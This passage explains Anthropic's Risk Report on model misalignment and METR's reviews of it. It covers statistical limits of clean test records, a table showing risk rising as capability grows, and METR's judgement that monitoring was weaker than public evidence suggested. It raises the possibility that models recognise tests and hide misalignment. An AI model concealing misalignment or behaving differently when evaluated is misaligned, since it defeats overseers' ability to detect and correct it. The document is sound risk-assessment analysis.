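| Alignment tests of these models | Unlikely |

Experience with earlier models can provide only limited support. Pervasive misalignment is a property of a whole model, so each model counts as one trial, however many conversations it has had. Suppose ten earlier models were free of it and the next one is exchangeable with them. If each model had a 26% chance of being misaligned, there would still be a 5% chance that all ten were free of it (0.74¹⁰). If Anthropic's methods would detect such misalignment only half the time, ten clean results would be consistent with a chance of misalignment of up to 52% per model.

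Combining the four arguments makes the case stronger than any one of them only to the extent that they can fail independently. If a model can hide misalignment by recognizing tests, its own clean results and those of its predecessors both become less informative. Anthropic notes in the report's limitations that models may recognize tests more often than it believes, and that capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale. A sudden change would also violate the assumption that the next model is exchangeable with earlier ones.

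### METR's reviews

*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is an October assessment by three METR researchers. They agreed, as a best guess, that the risk of catastrophic harm was low in July, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

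The review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact it. Jurkovic and colleagues say there were no redactions and that the company's comments did not change their conclusions.

A risk that is low because a model's capabilities are limited may not stay low in the next generation. For example, suppose a catastrophe requires a model to be misaligned, to be capable of causing it and to get past the safeguards, and only the capability changes between generations.

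| | Current model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that it is misaligned | 10% | 10% |
| Chance that it is capable enough, if misaligned | 1% | 50% |
| Chance that safeguards fail, if it is both | 50% | 50% |
| Chance of catastrophe | 0.05% | 2.5% |

The risk rises fiftyfold, although the model is no more likely to be misaligned and the safeguards are no worse. To keep the risk at 0.05%, the developer would have to make misalignment or safeguard failure fifty times less likely, and show that it had done so. The current model's clean record would help little with this, as with any failure that earlier generations couldn't have caused.

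Repeating the same assessment on the stronger model might not solve this. As with red-teaming, a favorable result means little unless the developer knows how often its methods miss a dangerous model. The developer could find out by testing those methods on models it has deliberately made misaligned.

Real use can supply some of the missing evidence, but only after release. In a March 2026 review of Anthropic's sabotage report on Opus 4.6, METR (2026) said it was more confident because the model had already been in public use for weeks without major incidents.

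Anthropic doesn't appear to have published a direct reply to the October review. Four days before the review was published, Abdullahi (2026) reported in *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* that the company was giving METR's researchers much broader access to its internal systems. That decision wasn't a response to the review, but it addresses one of the review's limitations.

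METR had extensive non-public data for its next review, which covered the risks of automated AI research. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR again agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for this risk. If so, Anthropic could rely less on its models' limited capabilities than its report suggested when assessing the next generation.
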